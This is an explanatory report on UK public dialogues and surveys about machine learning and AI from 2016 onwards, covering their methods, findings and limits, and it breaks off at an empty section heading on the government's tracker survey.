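# UK public dialogues on machine learning and AI: the Royal Society, Sciencewise and government

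## What a public dialogue is, and what the Royal Society's workshops found

A public dialogue is a set of workshops in which a small, mixed group of the public learns about a subject, questions specialists and discusses what to do about it. British government bodies and scientific institutions have used the method for more than twenty years, on subjects from fertility treatment to carbon capture. Since 2016, several dialogues have dealt with machine learning and artificial intelligence. Machine learning means programming a computer to find patterns in data and use them to improve, rather than follow fixed instructions. It is used in film recommendations, speech recognition and most of what is now called AI.

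The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, held workshops on machine learning in March 2016 and published the results in April 2017. In *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), the University of Oxford described the research as the UK's first in-depth assessment of public views on the subject.

### How a dialogue differs from a survey or a focus group

A survey puts the same questions to a large sample. Respondents get little time to think and almost no background, so on an unfamiliar subject the results mostly reflect first impressions. A focus group gives a handful of people an hour or two to talk, and the researcher usually wants to learn the opinions they already hold. The organisers of a public dialogue want to learn what people think after hearing evidence and debating it with specialists and each other.

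Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, a set of guiding principles whose current wording dates from January 2018, gives the fullest official definition of a public dialogue. Some of the deliberation must happen face to face, and the dialogue must come early enough to influence a decision. Whoever commissions it must be open to changing their mind. Participants advise ministers, who make the decisions. The principles rule out using a dialogue only to win acceptance for an existing policy.

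Practitioners have used the word "dialogue" loosely, applying it to citizens' juries, consensus conferences, standing panels and focus groups, according to the scholarly annex *Organisational and practitioner view of dialogue*. The annex also cites Sturgis (2014), who criticises advocates of dialogue for often overestimating how much the public wants to take part. In *Public dialogue*, the participation charity Involve traces the method partly to conflict resolution and mediation, and names its extreme reliance on the skill of facilitators as a weakness.

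### Sciencewise, the CDEI and DSIT

Sciencewise is the UK programme that advises on and helps fund public dialogues on science and technology. Its director, Katie Weeks, dates it to 2004 in *Sciencewise* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, funds it through the funding agency UK Research and Innovation. A public body planning a dialogue can get a dedicated adviser and matched funding for up to half the cost. In return, it must show a clear link to a policy decision, which Sciencewise calls a "policy hook", and know who will be listening to the results.

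Weeks's example of a successful dialogue is one from 2012 on a form of IVF that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator commissioned it and heard from more than 1,000 members of the public. The technique became legal in 2015 with little controversy, and Weeks gives the dialogue much of the credit. This is the programme's own account of its success, but it shows one way a dialogue can inform a decision, in which a regulator consults the public before writing a rule.

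The third body in this history is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which did not exist when the Royal Society began its workshops. The government announced it in November 2017 as its body on data and AI ethics, and later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Besides workshops, it has run a repeated survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, to track opinion over time.

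### A forerunner on government data

The government had meanwhile held a public dialogue on a related subject, the ethics of data science. In 2015 and 2016, three public bodies working as the Government Data Science Partnership were drafting an ethical framework for officials who analyse large datasets, and they wanted the public's views on it. The research company Ipsos MORI ran the dialogue, and Sciencewise helped oversee it. According to Ipsos MORI's *Public dialogue on the ethics of data science in government* (2016), 88 people in London, Taunton, Sheffield and Wolverhampton attended workshops and then returned for further sessions, and 2,003 people answered an online survey.

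Few participants knew what data science was, and many struggled to see its value until they saw real projects. They first asked whether they supported each project's policy aim and whether a computer added anything to existing methods. If the answer was no, many dismissed the project immediately. They weighed privacy, effectiveness and the consequences of error only after that. They set no fixed limits on what was acceptable. For example, using data on individuals to personalise careers advice was more acceptable than using it to improve public transport. More information made participants more willing to let government explore the field, but did not necessarily make them like a given project more.

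### The design of the Royal Society's dialogue

The Royal Society launched its machine learning project in November 2015, looking five to ten years ahead. It commissioned the public dialogue reported in Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). The findings went to the Society's Working Group, whose members joined the public in the discussions, and into its policy report, *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example* (2017). Because a learned society had commissioned the dialogue, no ministerial decision depended on the findings.

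After a survey of 978 people early in 2016, Ipsos MORI held two-part workshops that March in London, with 28 people, and Birmingham, with 27. Each group met on a Friday evening and all day Saturday. Recruiters found participants on the street, using quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. Two shorter evening sessions were aimed at specific groups. The Oxford session had ten people who were at ease with technology, and the Huddersfield session had eight who relied heavily on public services. The terminology is inconsistent here too. Ipsos MORI at one point calls the two shorter sessions focus groups, whereas the Royal Society's summary, *Machine learning: what do the public think?* (2017), counts all four as dialogue events.

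The Society then ran an online community, for which 244 people signed up, with five weeks of activities spread over three months. It used the community to test explanatory animations and infographics it was preparing and to explore people's worries further.

The discussions used case studies because hardly any participants knew the term "machine learning". One person in Birmingham wondered whether it meant people learning from machines. Organisers supplied examples in eight areas.

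| Area | What people discussed | How they tended to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Cancer screening; analysing voices for signs of Parkinson's disease or mental illness | The most support of all for physical illness, much less for mental illness |
| Social care | Robots that adapt to a home and help look after older people | Welcome for lifting and chores, resistance to any loss of human company |
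| Marketing | Tailored adverts and product suggestions | Low risk to society, little benefit to the shopper |
| Transport | Driverless vehicles | The greatest social risk, though liberating for those who cannot drive |
| Finance | Spotting fraud; warning customers who are about to overspend | Universal support for fraud checks, dislike of the warnings |
| Crime | Predicting crime patterns so that police can allocate officers | Good in principle, doubtful in practice |
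| Education | Courses that adapt to the learner | Broadly positive, above all for adults |
| Art | Poetry by an algorithm | The least risk and the least value |

### First reactions and lasting fears

Ipsos MORI sorted people's first responses into four types. Some people thought about how the technology could affect their own lives, for better or worse. Some saw an important development with risks and benefits for society. Others could not see how it would work, because they thought people were too individual for a machine to understand. Others were suspicious of its purpose. Almost everyone had more than one of these reactions, which continued to influence the discussion after people had learned more.

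Few participants were interested in the technical side of machine learning. They were content to know that an algorithm takes in data, makes predictions and learns from the results, and they assumed that nobody would keep using one that failed. "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot," said someone in Birmingham. Participants wanted to know about the people behind the technology.

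Participants repeatedly raised four fears, including harm and replacement. The fear of harm was mainly about physical accidents. Organisers asked the Birmingham group to compare a year in which human drivers cause 1,000 deaths with one in which driverless cars cause 500. Many felt that halving the deaths was not enough and wanted an assurance that there would be no accidents at all. The fear of replacement was about losing jobs and also skills, as people felt had already happened with map reading and remembering phone numbers.

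Some participants worried about depersonalisation because they feared losing an activity they loved, such as driving. Others expected an algorithm to group them with people who merely resembled them. This expectation also contributed to the fear of restriction, that a wrong label would limit people's choices, from the books a shop suggests to the career a school steers a child towards. Other participants thought recommendations widened their choice and compared them to browsing the shelves.

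Participants thought of risks more easily than benefits, and discussions often began with the risks. They did understand the main attraction of machine learning, that a machine can work through far more data than any person. They hoped it would save time for overstretched nurses and teachers, and some thought it might be fairer than a tired or prejudiced person.

### Five tests, and two cases put through them

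When people decided whether they liked an application in principle, Ipsos MORI found, they applied five overlapping tests:

- Intention: why is someone using the technology here, and what are their motives?
- Beneficiaries: does it help patients, pupils or society at large, or only a company?
- Necessity: does it do anything that people cannot already do well enough?
- Appropriateness: does it take away human contact that matters?
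- The machine's decision: will it decide something by itself, and how serious would a mistake be?

If an application passed, participants then weighed its risks and benefits more closely. Sometimes one test overrode the rest. Participants in the data science dialogue followed much the same order, considering purpose first and details later. This agreement is some evidence for the pattern, but the same company ran both dialogues, and both used case studies, which encourage people to judge case by case.

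Participants judged cancer screening favourably on every criterion. It was intended to improve medical care, and patients would benefit. The example they discussed, a Stanford project on breast cancer, showed the need for it. Specialists using microscopes had judged three features of a tumour, whereas the Stanford model measured 6,642 in the cancer and the tissue around it, outperformed the specialists and found useful features that nobody had known about. On appropriateness and the seriousness of the decision, participants supported its use but repeatedly said that a human doctor must review the diagnosis, decide on treatment and break the news. With that safeguard, they rated the social risk as low.

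The example convinced many participants that machine learning could work at all. But it was a success story, and it concerned prognosis, the likely course of the disease, while the discussion was mostly about diagnosis. The same participants were mostly sceptical about using machine learning in mental health, where they had seen no such proof. They doubted that software could tell illness from grief on the anniversary of a death. One woman, who had seen three or four psychologists before getting a diagnosis, disagreed and thought a computer would have been quicker.

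Participants approved of the intention behind crime prediction, believed the public would benefit, and saw a need for anything that helped a stretched police force. But they questioned whether it was appropriate and worried about the consequences of mistakes. They reasoned that an algorithm trained on past crime records would send officers back to the same districts and groups, give a statistical excuse for profiling, and harm people who had done nothing wrong. A district known as a crime hotspot might lose its residents and become more dangerous. Most participants worried less about their own privacy than about whether others would be treated fairly, and they disagreed about whether the help to the police was worth it.

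The organisers influenced this verdict too. They told participants that an algorithm is only as good as its data, using the example of image software that learns mainly from photographs of white people and then mislabels other faces. Participants had raised the worry about wrong labels unprompted, but the organisers introduced the idea of statistical stereotyping. The online community later ranked nine applications by usefulness and put breast cancer diagnosis first, with predictive policing and driverless cars tied for last.

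### The machine's poem

For the art case, organisers showed a video with two poems, one by an algorithm and one by the modernist writer Gertrude Stein, without saying which was which. They had picked an abstract Stein poem to seem "less human" and paired it with conventional, emotive verse by the algorithm. Most people thought the algorithm's poem was the human one, but the choice of poems weakens this result as evidence of the algorithm's ability.

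In the discussion afterwards, some participants held that a poem expresses a life, so a machine cannot write one. Others cared only about how a poem affected them, and liked the machine's poem better. Both groups agreed that machine poetry was harmless but added little to society, since people have always written poems and need no help. According to Ipsos MORI, machine poetry was the clearest failure of the necessity test. Machine-written poems have since become commonplace, and anyone can ask a chatbot for one. In a later UK government dialogue, most participants felt that AI tools were not difficult to use.

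### What participants could not settle

The organisers raised ethics and regulation at the end of the events. Participants could not agree on a general ethical framework, and did not always agree on whether "ethics" meant the decent use of automation, the conduct of research, or moral behaviour by the machine itself. Most thought a machine could not behave morally. They said that it follows logic and rules, and that people disagree about moral dilemmas anyway. They wanted enough human involvement for someone to be answerable when things went wrong.

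Participants agreed that there should be some regulation. Most expected government to be involved but tended to prefer one or more independent regulators, publicly funded and at a distance from ministers. They worried that companies would develop abroad whatever Britain banned. Beyond that, they had no firm view of how regulation would work. Ipsos MORI attributed this partly to the workshops' design, because participants spent a day learning that everything depends on the application and were then asked for rules to cover every application. Their difficulty in answering is therefore poor evidence that the public has nothing to say about regulation.

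Participants had clearer views about data and explanations. Many strongly objected to companies passing personal data to third parties, such as a supermarket giving shopping records to an insurer. Although few cared how algorithms work, participants wanted to know why a machine had reached a decision about them. In Oxford, the example was a refused mortgage, because an applicant who never learns the reason cannot do anything about it. A Birmingham group wanted explanations because otherwise a glitch might unfairly turn down many people without anyone noticing.

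Machine learning researchers called part of this problem interpretability. In a 2016 session called *People and machines* at NIPS, one of their main conferences, Sabine Hauert described the Society's dialogue and Zoubin Ghahramani spoke about research into transparency and interpretability.

### What 73 people can show

The workshops and evening groups had 73 participants in total, of whom only the 55 in London and Birmingham went through the longer process. The Oxford and Huddersfield groups were unusual by design. Percentages based on these participants would be a poor guide to opinion across the country, and Ipsos MORI gave none. It used words like "many" and "a few" in its report and asked readers to treat them as indicative.

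The online community was larger but no more representative. Its members had volunteered, most through a specialist recruitment company, and Ipsos MORI thought they were probably more engaged than the general population. More than half of the 244 members were between 45 and 64, and ten were under 25. The activities also focused on concerns, so the questions partly account for any gloomier tone in the responses.

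Ipsos MORI defended the method by arguing that qualitative research explains why people hold a view rather than how many hold it. A minority opinion can be important, and an idea that comes up often can hide people's real motives. The company therefore reported how strongly people felt and offered the results as illustrations, to identify issues worth further study. Sciencewise also says that dialogues are not fully representative, but it goes further than Ipsos MORI in expecting the considered advice of such a group to give "strong indications" of how the public at large feels.

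The five tests and four fears are a believable list of what people consider when they think about machine learning, and a different 73 people would probably have produced a similar one. The workshops can't show how widely each fear is shared, or which would win in a national argument over predictive policing.

The choice of subjects limits the findings further. The organisers picked the eight areas and largely left out robotics, employment and automated decisions within government. Participants of all ages and backgrounds still raised jobs repeatedly, which suggests a deep fear of being replaced. But they had no case study on employment to work through, so their views on it are closer to first impressions than their views on cancer screening are. The dialogue also offers little evidence of what people think about automated decisions by the state, the use of machine learning that government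 controls most directly.

Ipsos MORI noted that participants in earlier dialogues liked the idea of a two-way conversation with scientists, even if they would not want to join one themselves. This fits Sturgis's complaint about the method's advocates.

### *Digital Natives*

In October 2017 the Royal Society published a follow-up dialogue with "digital natives", people who have grown up with digital technology. Kantar, the research company behind the *Science Education Tracker 2019* module on machine learning, reported in its summary of the dialogue that young adults were more familiar with machine learning and more positive about it. The dialogue covered an age group that had been scarce in the online community. Its result is consistent with the workshops, where people at ease with technology were often more open to its benefits.

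The label "digital natives" can mislead, however, because someone can use recommendations every day and know little about the data behind them. In preliminary results from the University of Liverpool's *Forget 'digital natives'* (2020), 54% of young people fell into one of the two groups with the weakest understanding of how companies collect and use their data. The other group consisted of people who make limited use of the internet, usually over 55. In the 2016 dialogue on government data, Ipsos MORI had already found that differences in opinion did not follow age neatly. They depended more on how much people dealt with public services and what they thought the state was for.

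## Workshops held for government since 2019

Participants ended the 2016 workshops unsure how to regulate machine learning as a whole. In 2019 the CDEI held workshops on a narrower subject, online targeting, and spent half the time on remedies. Online targeting means using data about people to predict and choose what content or advertising each of them sees. Later government projects covered AI in public services, policing and everyday life, and research that uses data from private companies.

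### Online targeting, 2019

In the 2018 Budget, the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the CDEI to review online targeting. The CDEI and Sciencewise planned a public dialogue to inform the review. They originally planned for at least 105 people in three or more places, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Public Dialogue*, a tender document that UK SBS, the government's procurement company, issued in February 2019. Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) reports that 147 people took part in seven places in June and July 2019.

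Full-day workshops in London, Tamworth and Cardiff brought together 87 adults who broadly reflected the local population. The other 60 participants attended evening workshops in Falkirk, Southampton, Newcastle and Leeds. Each evening workshop was for one group whose concerns the organisers wanted to understand better: people with experience of mental health problems, people aged 16 to 18, members of ethnic minorities, and people in financial difficulty. Every group met twice, three weeks apart. Participants received cash so that they could attend whatever their finances.

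On the first day, participants talked about how they used the internet and designed imaginary online services before hearing how targeting works. An algorithm builds a profile of a person from what they do online and other known or estimated facts about them, uses the profile to select what to show them, and learns from their response. Participants then discussed hypothetical case studies of benefits and harms.

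Participants could keep a diary of their online experiences before the second day. On that day, they heard about existing rules and conflicting opinions on who should act. They also looked at mock-ups of possible remedies, such as an alert about unreliable content. Researchers, people from the online industry and people who support internet users joined the discussions and answered questions.

### How opinions changed

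Participants mostly liked targeting at first. Every group built some personalisation into its imaginary service, and many people had saved money through a targeted offer. Participants knew that their browsing affected the adverts they saw, but few realised that their social media feeds were personalised. They tended to overestimate how much data companies collect, for example by assuming that microphones picked up their conversations. But they underestimated what an algorithm can work out, such as someone's personality, from the data it has.

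The explanation shocked all the participants, including those who thought they knew about data. As they learned more, their worries became stronger and more numerous. At first they worried most about people they saw as vulnerable, such as children, older people and people with addictions or little money, and rarely included themselves. Later they began to accept that almost anyone could be vulnerable at some point in their life.

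Their worries about content changed in a similar way. Some had worried about coming across something unpleasant by accident, but the greater fear became that months of recommendations could gradually make someone's views more extreme. Six participants described close relatives who had developed more extreme views related to anorexia or conspiracy theories. They attributed this at least partly to recommendations, though their accounts can't establish the cause.

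The organisers' choices explain some of this growing concern. The CDEI wanted to know about seven areas, including addictive products, exploitation of vulnerable people and political advertising, and Ipsos MORI acknowledged that this gave them more weight in the discussion. However, an earlier CDEI review of research had also found that people become less comfortable with targeting as they understand it better, so the workshops' design is probably not the only reason concern grew. No participants raised unfair discrimination unprompted, so Ipsos MORI asked five of them about it in telephone interviews afterwards.

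Most participants valued targeting but could not decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They would probably have supported it if their concerns had been addressed. A smaller number were sure the benefits were greater. About as many thought the harms were greater, mainly because of how much data companies collect, and they were the least likely to change their minds. Almost everyone, including many of the strongest supporters, wanted some change.

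### What participants wanted done about targeting

Participants thought users should make their own choices online but could not do so without better tools from companies. They did not expect companies to provide those tools unless government forced them to. Most of those who had tried to change their settings for the diary exercise found them hard to locate and use, and many suspected this was deliberate. They wanted simple settings that would ideally carry over from one service to another.

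Many participants initially wanted to ban false or extreme content. Support for bans fell when they considered that a ban might hide footage of protests or historical events, and that companies would have to define what was false. Most preferred to make such content less prominent and add information about its reliability.

Protecting vulnerable people was harder, because a company can only spot them by monitoring everyone. Some participants would accept more monitoring, particularly to identify children, but wanted reassurance about what would happen to the data. A common compromise was to let people declare a vulnerability themselves and to allow cautious monitoring, with consent, to find a small number of others. Participants still disagreed about whether openly offering someone help might do more harm than good.

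Participants wanted to know who was targeting them with political adverts, why, and how the message differed from what other people saw. They also liked the idea of public archives where journalists, researchers and regulators could check the adverts.

Participants expected government to hold companies to account but agreed less on how. They were still much more specific than participants in 2016 had been, and the concrete examples clearly helped. A survey that Ipsos MORI ran after the workshops also found strong support for an independent regulator. But workshop participants were often reacting to remedies the organisers had prepared, so their preferences are better evidence of what people would accept than of what they would have proposed themselves.

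### Foundation models in public services, 2023

About six months after the release of ChatGPT, the CDEI commissioned research on foundation models, large AI models that can do many tasks. CDEI's *Public perceptions towards the use of foundation models in the public sector* calls the sessions focus groups, and they were much shorter than the targeting workshops. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy held six two-hour online groups of about seven people each between 31 May and 5 June, according to its report *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023). Four groups were drawn from the general public and divided by age and social grade. The fifth was made up of confident users of language models, and the sixth of public sector workers, including health and education staff.

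Almost nobody outside the group of confident users knew the term "foundation model", but many had heard of ChatGPT. One person said it was "like a new toy". After an explanation and a demonstration, participants discussed possible uses in public services. They had little fundamental objection to any of these uses, provided the models were accurate. They thought a model would save no time if staff had to check everything it produced. Someone who worked in education wondered whether marking homework with a model would take as long as marking it without one.

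Participants supported medical research most, because it might cure diseases and a mistake would be less likely to harm a particular person directly. They were also comfortable using models to help plan towns and cities. They were more cautious about models that assisted doctors or call-centre staff dealing with social security claims, where a wrong answer could directly affect someone. They saw little risk to individuals in using models to draft ministers' documents, but also little benefit to the public.

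Participants wanted a person to be accountable for decisions, because a model could not explain why it had produced an answer. One participant said AI should be "an assistance tool not a decision-making tool". Participants also worried about the effect on work, more about people losing skills than about whole jobs disappearing. Public sector workers worried less, because they were under pressure and saw staff shortages around them.

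Thinks Insight & Strategy recommended that government start with low-risk uses and make clear who is accountable. Its communication advice included emphasising that models enhance human work, which could help calm fears about job cuts. The research is therefore partly a guide to winning public support, which Sciencewise's principles do not allow as the sole aim of a dialogue. The group sessions were also too short for much deliberation, so their results are closer to first impressions than the results on online targeting are.

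The Department for Transport commissioned research from Thinks Insight & Strategy on using generative AI to analyse responses to public consultations and draft replies to letters. The resulting report, *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, describes deliberative workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow, with 24 people at each.

### Research using smart data, 2024

Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, gives researchers secure access to what it calls smart data, the data people generate when they shop online, use social media or look up directions. Private companies hold much of this data. The programme commissioned a dialogue with Sciencewise before funding its main data services, while it could still change its plans.

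The *SDR UK Public Dialogue Report 2025* (Farrow, Ridpath and colleagues, 2025) describes five workshops with 72 people from Belfast, Gateshead, Inverness, London and Newport. Over four weeks in September and October 2024, participants spent 16.5 hours online and in person discussing research priorities, the role of companies and the handling of data.

Participants began with suspicions much like those in the targeting dialogue, mainly that someone would misuse their data for marketing or fraud. But here they became more enthusiastic as they learned more, partly because of the Five Safes, a set of checks on who can use sensitive data, for what purpose and under what conditions. By the end, several thought that too many restrictions could mean missed opportunities.

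Learning more therefore does not always shift people's views on using data in the same direction. Participants in the targeting workshops discovered a commercial system larger and more sophisticated than they had realised, while those in the smart data workshops learned about public benefits and safeguards. The source of the information may also matter, because staff from the programme under discussion helped answer participants' questions. An oversight group of 19 specialists, including people from the consumer organisations Which? and Citizens Advice, advised on the information participants received.

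Participants remained sceptical of companies' motives, though less so when they heard about safeguards and saw that public benefit came first. They also doubted that research would influence policy, because they had little trust in government. They wanted the public to help choose research priorities and define public benefit, but were more willing to leave technical matters such as data security to experts.

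### AI in policing

The Home Office and Sciencewise funded a dialogue on police use of AI, and the results apparently came out around mid-2025. In online and in-person workshops, 58 people heard from specialists in AI and policing. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, the participants identified four potential strengths. They thought AI had great potential to improve policing, were impressed by its speed, expected it to reduce human error, and saw it as a way to prevent crime rather than only respond to it.

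They were also much less comfortable if no human oversaw the system, especially when it contributed to decisions, and they expected police to review its output first. They thought AI lacked the empathy and nuance that some police work needs, and they worried about breaches of sensitive data. They expected AI to make errors and possibly reinforce unjustified biases, and thought police would have to manage these risks actively.

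Participants thus hoped that AI would reduce mistakes but expected it to make some of its own. These hopes and fears are compatible if officers and software catch each other's errors, but not if officers accept whatever the software suggests. Participants in the Royal Society's earlier dialogue also had mixed feelings about crime prediction. The two lists from the policing dialogue do not show where participants disagreed or how many held each opinion, so they are not enough to determine which uses people would accept.

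### AI skills for life and work

In January 2026 the government published a dialogue on the skills people will need as AI spreads. Ipsos (formerly Ipsos MORI) carried out the research, with support from DSIT, as part of a larger project between November 2023 and March 2025. In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT, divided its work among other departments and moved responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

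*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes about 13.5 hours of discussion with 45 members of the public. Participants considered scenarios for AI two, five and ten years ahead, covering home, leisure, travel, education, health care and work.

Most participants did not expect to need more skills to use AI in the next ten years, because they thought the tools would become even easier to use. They were more interested in understanding AI well enough to control when it was used. This partly reflects how they defined skills, by which they mostly meant getting a tool to do what they wanted. The wider project's definition also included understanding risks, ethics and privacy.

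Participants often could not tell whether a product used AI. Spotify's "AI DJ" obviously did, but they were less sure about auto-tuned songs. They expected AI to become harder to spot as it improves. They generally wanted whoever uses AI to label the results, and did not think the public should have to detect it.

Participants disagreed most clearly about hiring and self-driving cars. Some hoped that software would judge applicants more fairly than a manager who rejects people with foreign-sounding names, while others expected it to copy existing biases. Some thought that well-tested self-driving cars would eventually be safer than human drivers, though perhaps only after more than ten years. Others wanted a person in control when lives were at risk, and one woman opposed self-driving cars altogether because she considered driving a life skill.

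In education and health care, participants wanted AI to help staff without replacing them. "Having a meal served by a robot is fine," said one woman, but she thought hospital patients would lose some of the human contact they need. Participants also worried that better-off families would get better AI tools, and wanted schools to provide equal access. Seaman and colleagues state that their findings do not represent government policy.

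### Which conditions recur

Participants in these projects repeatedly wanted people to stay in control, but the kind of control they wanted depended on the use. For policing, they wanted someone to check the output before a decision was made, and for foundation models, someone to be answerable for the result. Online targeting involves far too many automatic choices for a person to review each one, and participants in that project asked for better user controls. Across the projects, participants wanted the most human involvement where a mistake could seriously affect an individual or where the work required empathy. They were more relaxed about using AI to analyse large amounts of data for research or planning.

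Participants cared most about public benefit in public services and research. It was one of the four main values in the smart data dialogue, and it explains much of the support for medical research in the foundation model groups. Participants in 2016 had also judged applications by who would benefit. But people discussing online targeting cared more about convenience and relevant offers for themselves, and were slower to see benefits for society.

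Transparency came up often too, though people wanted different information in each case: who had targeted an advert, whether content was made with AI, or which companies were involved in research. Participants in the smart data workshops also wanted to know how research affected policy. Few of these requests were for technical details about an algorithm, which had not interested most people in 2016 either.

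The evidence on independent oversight is more mixed. Participants asked for it most clearly in the targeting and smart data dialogues, where they distrusted private companies. On oversight, participants in the policing dialogue mainly wanted a human to check the system, which police officers could do themselves. In the AI skills dialogue, people wanted safeguards but doubted that regulating hiring would reassure anyone, because it would be difficult to check every employer. These findings support outside scrutiny of companies better than they support a single regulator for all AI.

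The similarities between the projects are useful evidence, but the projects, like Ipsos MORI's two earlier dialogues, were not fully independent of each other. Between them, Ipsos and Thinks Insight & Strategy ran the projects on targeting, foundation models, smart data and AI skills, and they often asked participants to consider benefits, harms and safeguards.

### Independent evaluation and work outside government

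Independent evaluators examined at least two of the dialogues. UK SBS offered up to £23,000 for an evaluation of the online targeting dialogue. Farrow and colleagues explain that the company Graphic Science had the job of assessing the smart data dialogue's process, the reliability of its findings and their early effect on stakeholders. No findings from either evaluation appear to have been published, so most of what is known about the quality of the workshops comes from the organisations that commissioned and ran them. Oversight groups helped keep the information balanced, but they advised on the dialogues and did not evaluate them afterwards.

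Organisations outside government have used similar methods. The Health Foundation, a charity, combined a national poll with a UK-wide deliberative exercise in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026). The CDEI had also combined workshops with a survey in 2019. The Health Foundation's main subject was regulation, whereas most of the government projects began with possible uses of the technology.

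### No known dialogue on advanced AI

There is no known public dialogue on advanced or autonomous AI by DSIT, UK Research and Innovation or the AI Security Institute. The institute, the government body that studies risks from the most capable AI systems, moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026. One of the three bodies may have held a dialogue without publicising it, but the known government workshops have dealt with more familiar uses of AI and data.

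The government has consulted specialists about more advanced systems. For the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials worked with the AI Security Institute, DSIT and experts from government, universities and industry to describe how AI might develop. Policymakers had already used an earlier set of scenarios to test their plans.

The closest evidence of public views on much more capable AI is limited. Participants in the AI skills dialogue looked ten years ahead, but mostly at everyday life and work. In the 2023 focus groups, some people had heard warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but Thinks Insight & Strategy found that participants did not share this fear or raise it themselves. The groups were discussing tasks such as marking homework and drafting documents, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would think about much more capable AI after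 several days of evidence and debate.

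## What surveys have measured since 2016

Surveys can show how common an opinion is across the country, which the workshops and focus groups were too small to do.

### The Royal Society's survey of 2016

Between 22 January and 8 February 2016, a few weeks before the Royal Society's workshops, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain. It weighted the answers to match the population.

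Only 9% had heard of machine learning (14% of men and 4% of women). Interviewers then defined it as the ability of machines to adapt, learn and make decisions "on their own without a human giving them ongoing instructions", and read out eight examples. Most people (89%) had seen or heard something about at least one example. Of these, 75% had come across the technology in the mainstream media, 21% in books, films or games, and only 1% through work.

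When asked about machine learning in general, 29% thought the benefits were greater than the risks, 29% thought the risks were greater, and 36% thought they were equal. Only 7% said they didn't know, although 91% had never heard the term before the interview. Some of those who answered "equal" probably had no opinion.

The question's introduction may also have influenced people. It gave two examples of benefits, diagnosing diseases and making public transport more efficient, and described computers as adding to what people can do. The only risks it mentioned were that computers sometimes learn imperfectly and that there were "possible dangers if a computer makes a decision rather than a human". People who had just learned what machine learning was heard nothing about jobs, which workshop participants later raised repeatedly. Everyone heard the same introduction, so its effect cannot be measured.

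Opinions differed much more when interviewers asked about particular uses.

| Use | Had heard of it | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 73% | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 76% | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnose patients | 47% | 40% | 23% | 30% |
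| Robots that adapt to the home, for example to help care for older people | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 75% | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Websites or adverts chosen from browsing habits | 66% | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Robots for the armed forces that make their own decisions | 44% | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Computers that invest in the stock market | 30% | 18% | 31% | 41% |

The wording may explain some of these differences, because the facial recognition example mentioned its benefit, catching criminals, but not mistaken identity. Workshop participants were more doubtful about police use of machine learning after discussing bias, though they were considering crime prediction rather than facial recognition. Familiarity does not explain the differences, because about as many people had heard of driverless vehicles as of facial recognition.

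Men, graduates and people in better-paid occupations were generally more positive. In the highest social grades, 40% thought the benefits of machine learning were greater than the risks, compared with 21% in the lowest. Military robots were the exception, with 56% of people in the highest grades saying the risks were greater, compared with 37% in the lowest.

### Government's role and who to blame

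Respondents also chose between four statements about government's role. The largest group, 37%, wanted government to leave development to the private sector but set rules. Another 34% wanted government to fund research, 12% wanted private development without rules, and 8% wanted government to discourage the technology, for example by law.

Ipsos MORI added the first two figures and reported that 71% wanted government to play some role. Discouraging the technology is also a role, so the total could be 79%. But neither figure measures support for regulation, since people who chose funding could not say whether they also wanted rules.

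Respondents agreed even less about who should bear the most responsibility when machine learning goes wrong. About a third (32%) chose the organisation that the operator and machine work for, 20% the manufacturer, 12% the government and 10% the operator. Only 3% blamed the machine.

### The test of human approval

Ipsos MORI gave each half of the sample, 489 people, a different version of one question. Both halves imagined investing their retirement savings with a company whose computer adapts to the financial market and chooses the investments. In the first version, the computer invests the money without anyone's approval. In the second, it notifies an investment adviser, who decides whether to go ahead.

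In the first group, 24% were very or fairly comfortable with the process, compared with 34% in the second. The standard error of that 10-point difference, assuming two simple random samples, is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 489 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 489) ≈ 0.029

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference probably lies between 4 and 16 points. Weighting makes the margin somewhat wider, but it would have to grow by about three quarters to equal the 10-point difference. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that people were assigned to the two halves of the sample at random.

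The adviser had a greater effect on the strongest objections. In the first group, 44% were "not at all comfortable", compared with 25% in the second. Many people seem to have moved from strong to milder discomfort, and 62% of the second group were still uncomfortable.

This is good evidence that human approval makes people feel better about an automated decision, at least when their savings are at stake. It does not show that approval is enough to make the decision acceptable. The test also had no third version in which an adviser chose the investments without a computer, so some of the remaining discomfort may be about risking retirement savings at all. The test does not show what people liked about the adviser, who might catch errors, understand their circumstances or be someone to blame.

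### How the government's tracker survey works

The Royal Society's survey measured opinion at one point in time, whereas the CDEI started a tracker survey to measure change. *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (CDEI, 2022) presents the first results and a plan to repeat the survey at consistent intervals. The second wave came about six months after the first, and the next two at intervals of about a year.

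The research company Savanta ran all four waves. Each time, more than 4,000 UK adults answered online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade. For wave 2, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation excluded anyone who had taken part in wave 1, in case they had learned something from the first questionnaire. Wave 4 included extra people from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

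An online survey misses people who are rarely online, so Savanta also telephoned about 200 people with very low digital familiarity in each wave. People qualified if they agreed with at least three of five statements, such as that they found smartphones difficult or usually got help with the internet. Saying that they did not do the activity at all counted as agreeing. The CDEI reported their answers separately and advised caution in comparing them with the online results, because people may answer differently by telephone.

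### Awareness and expectations, 2021 to 2024

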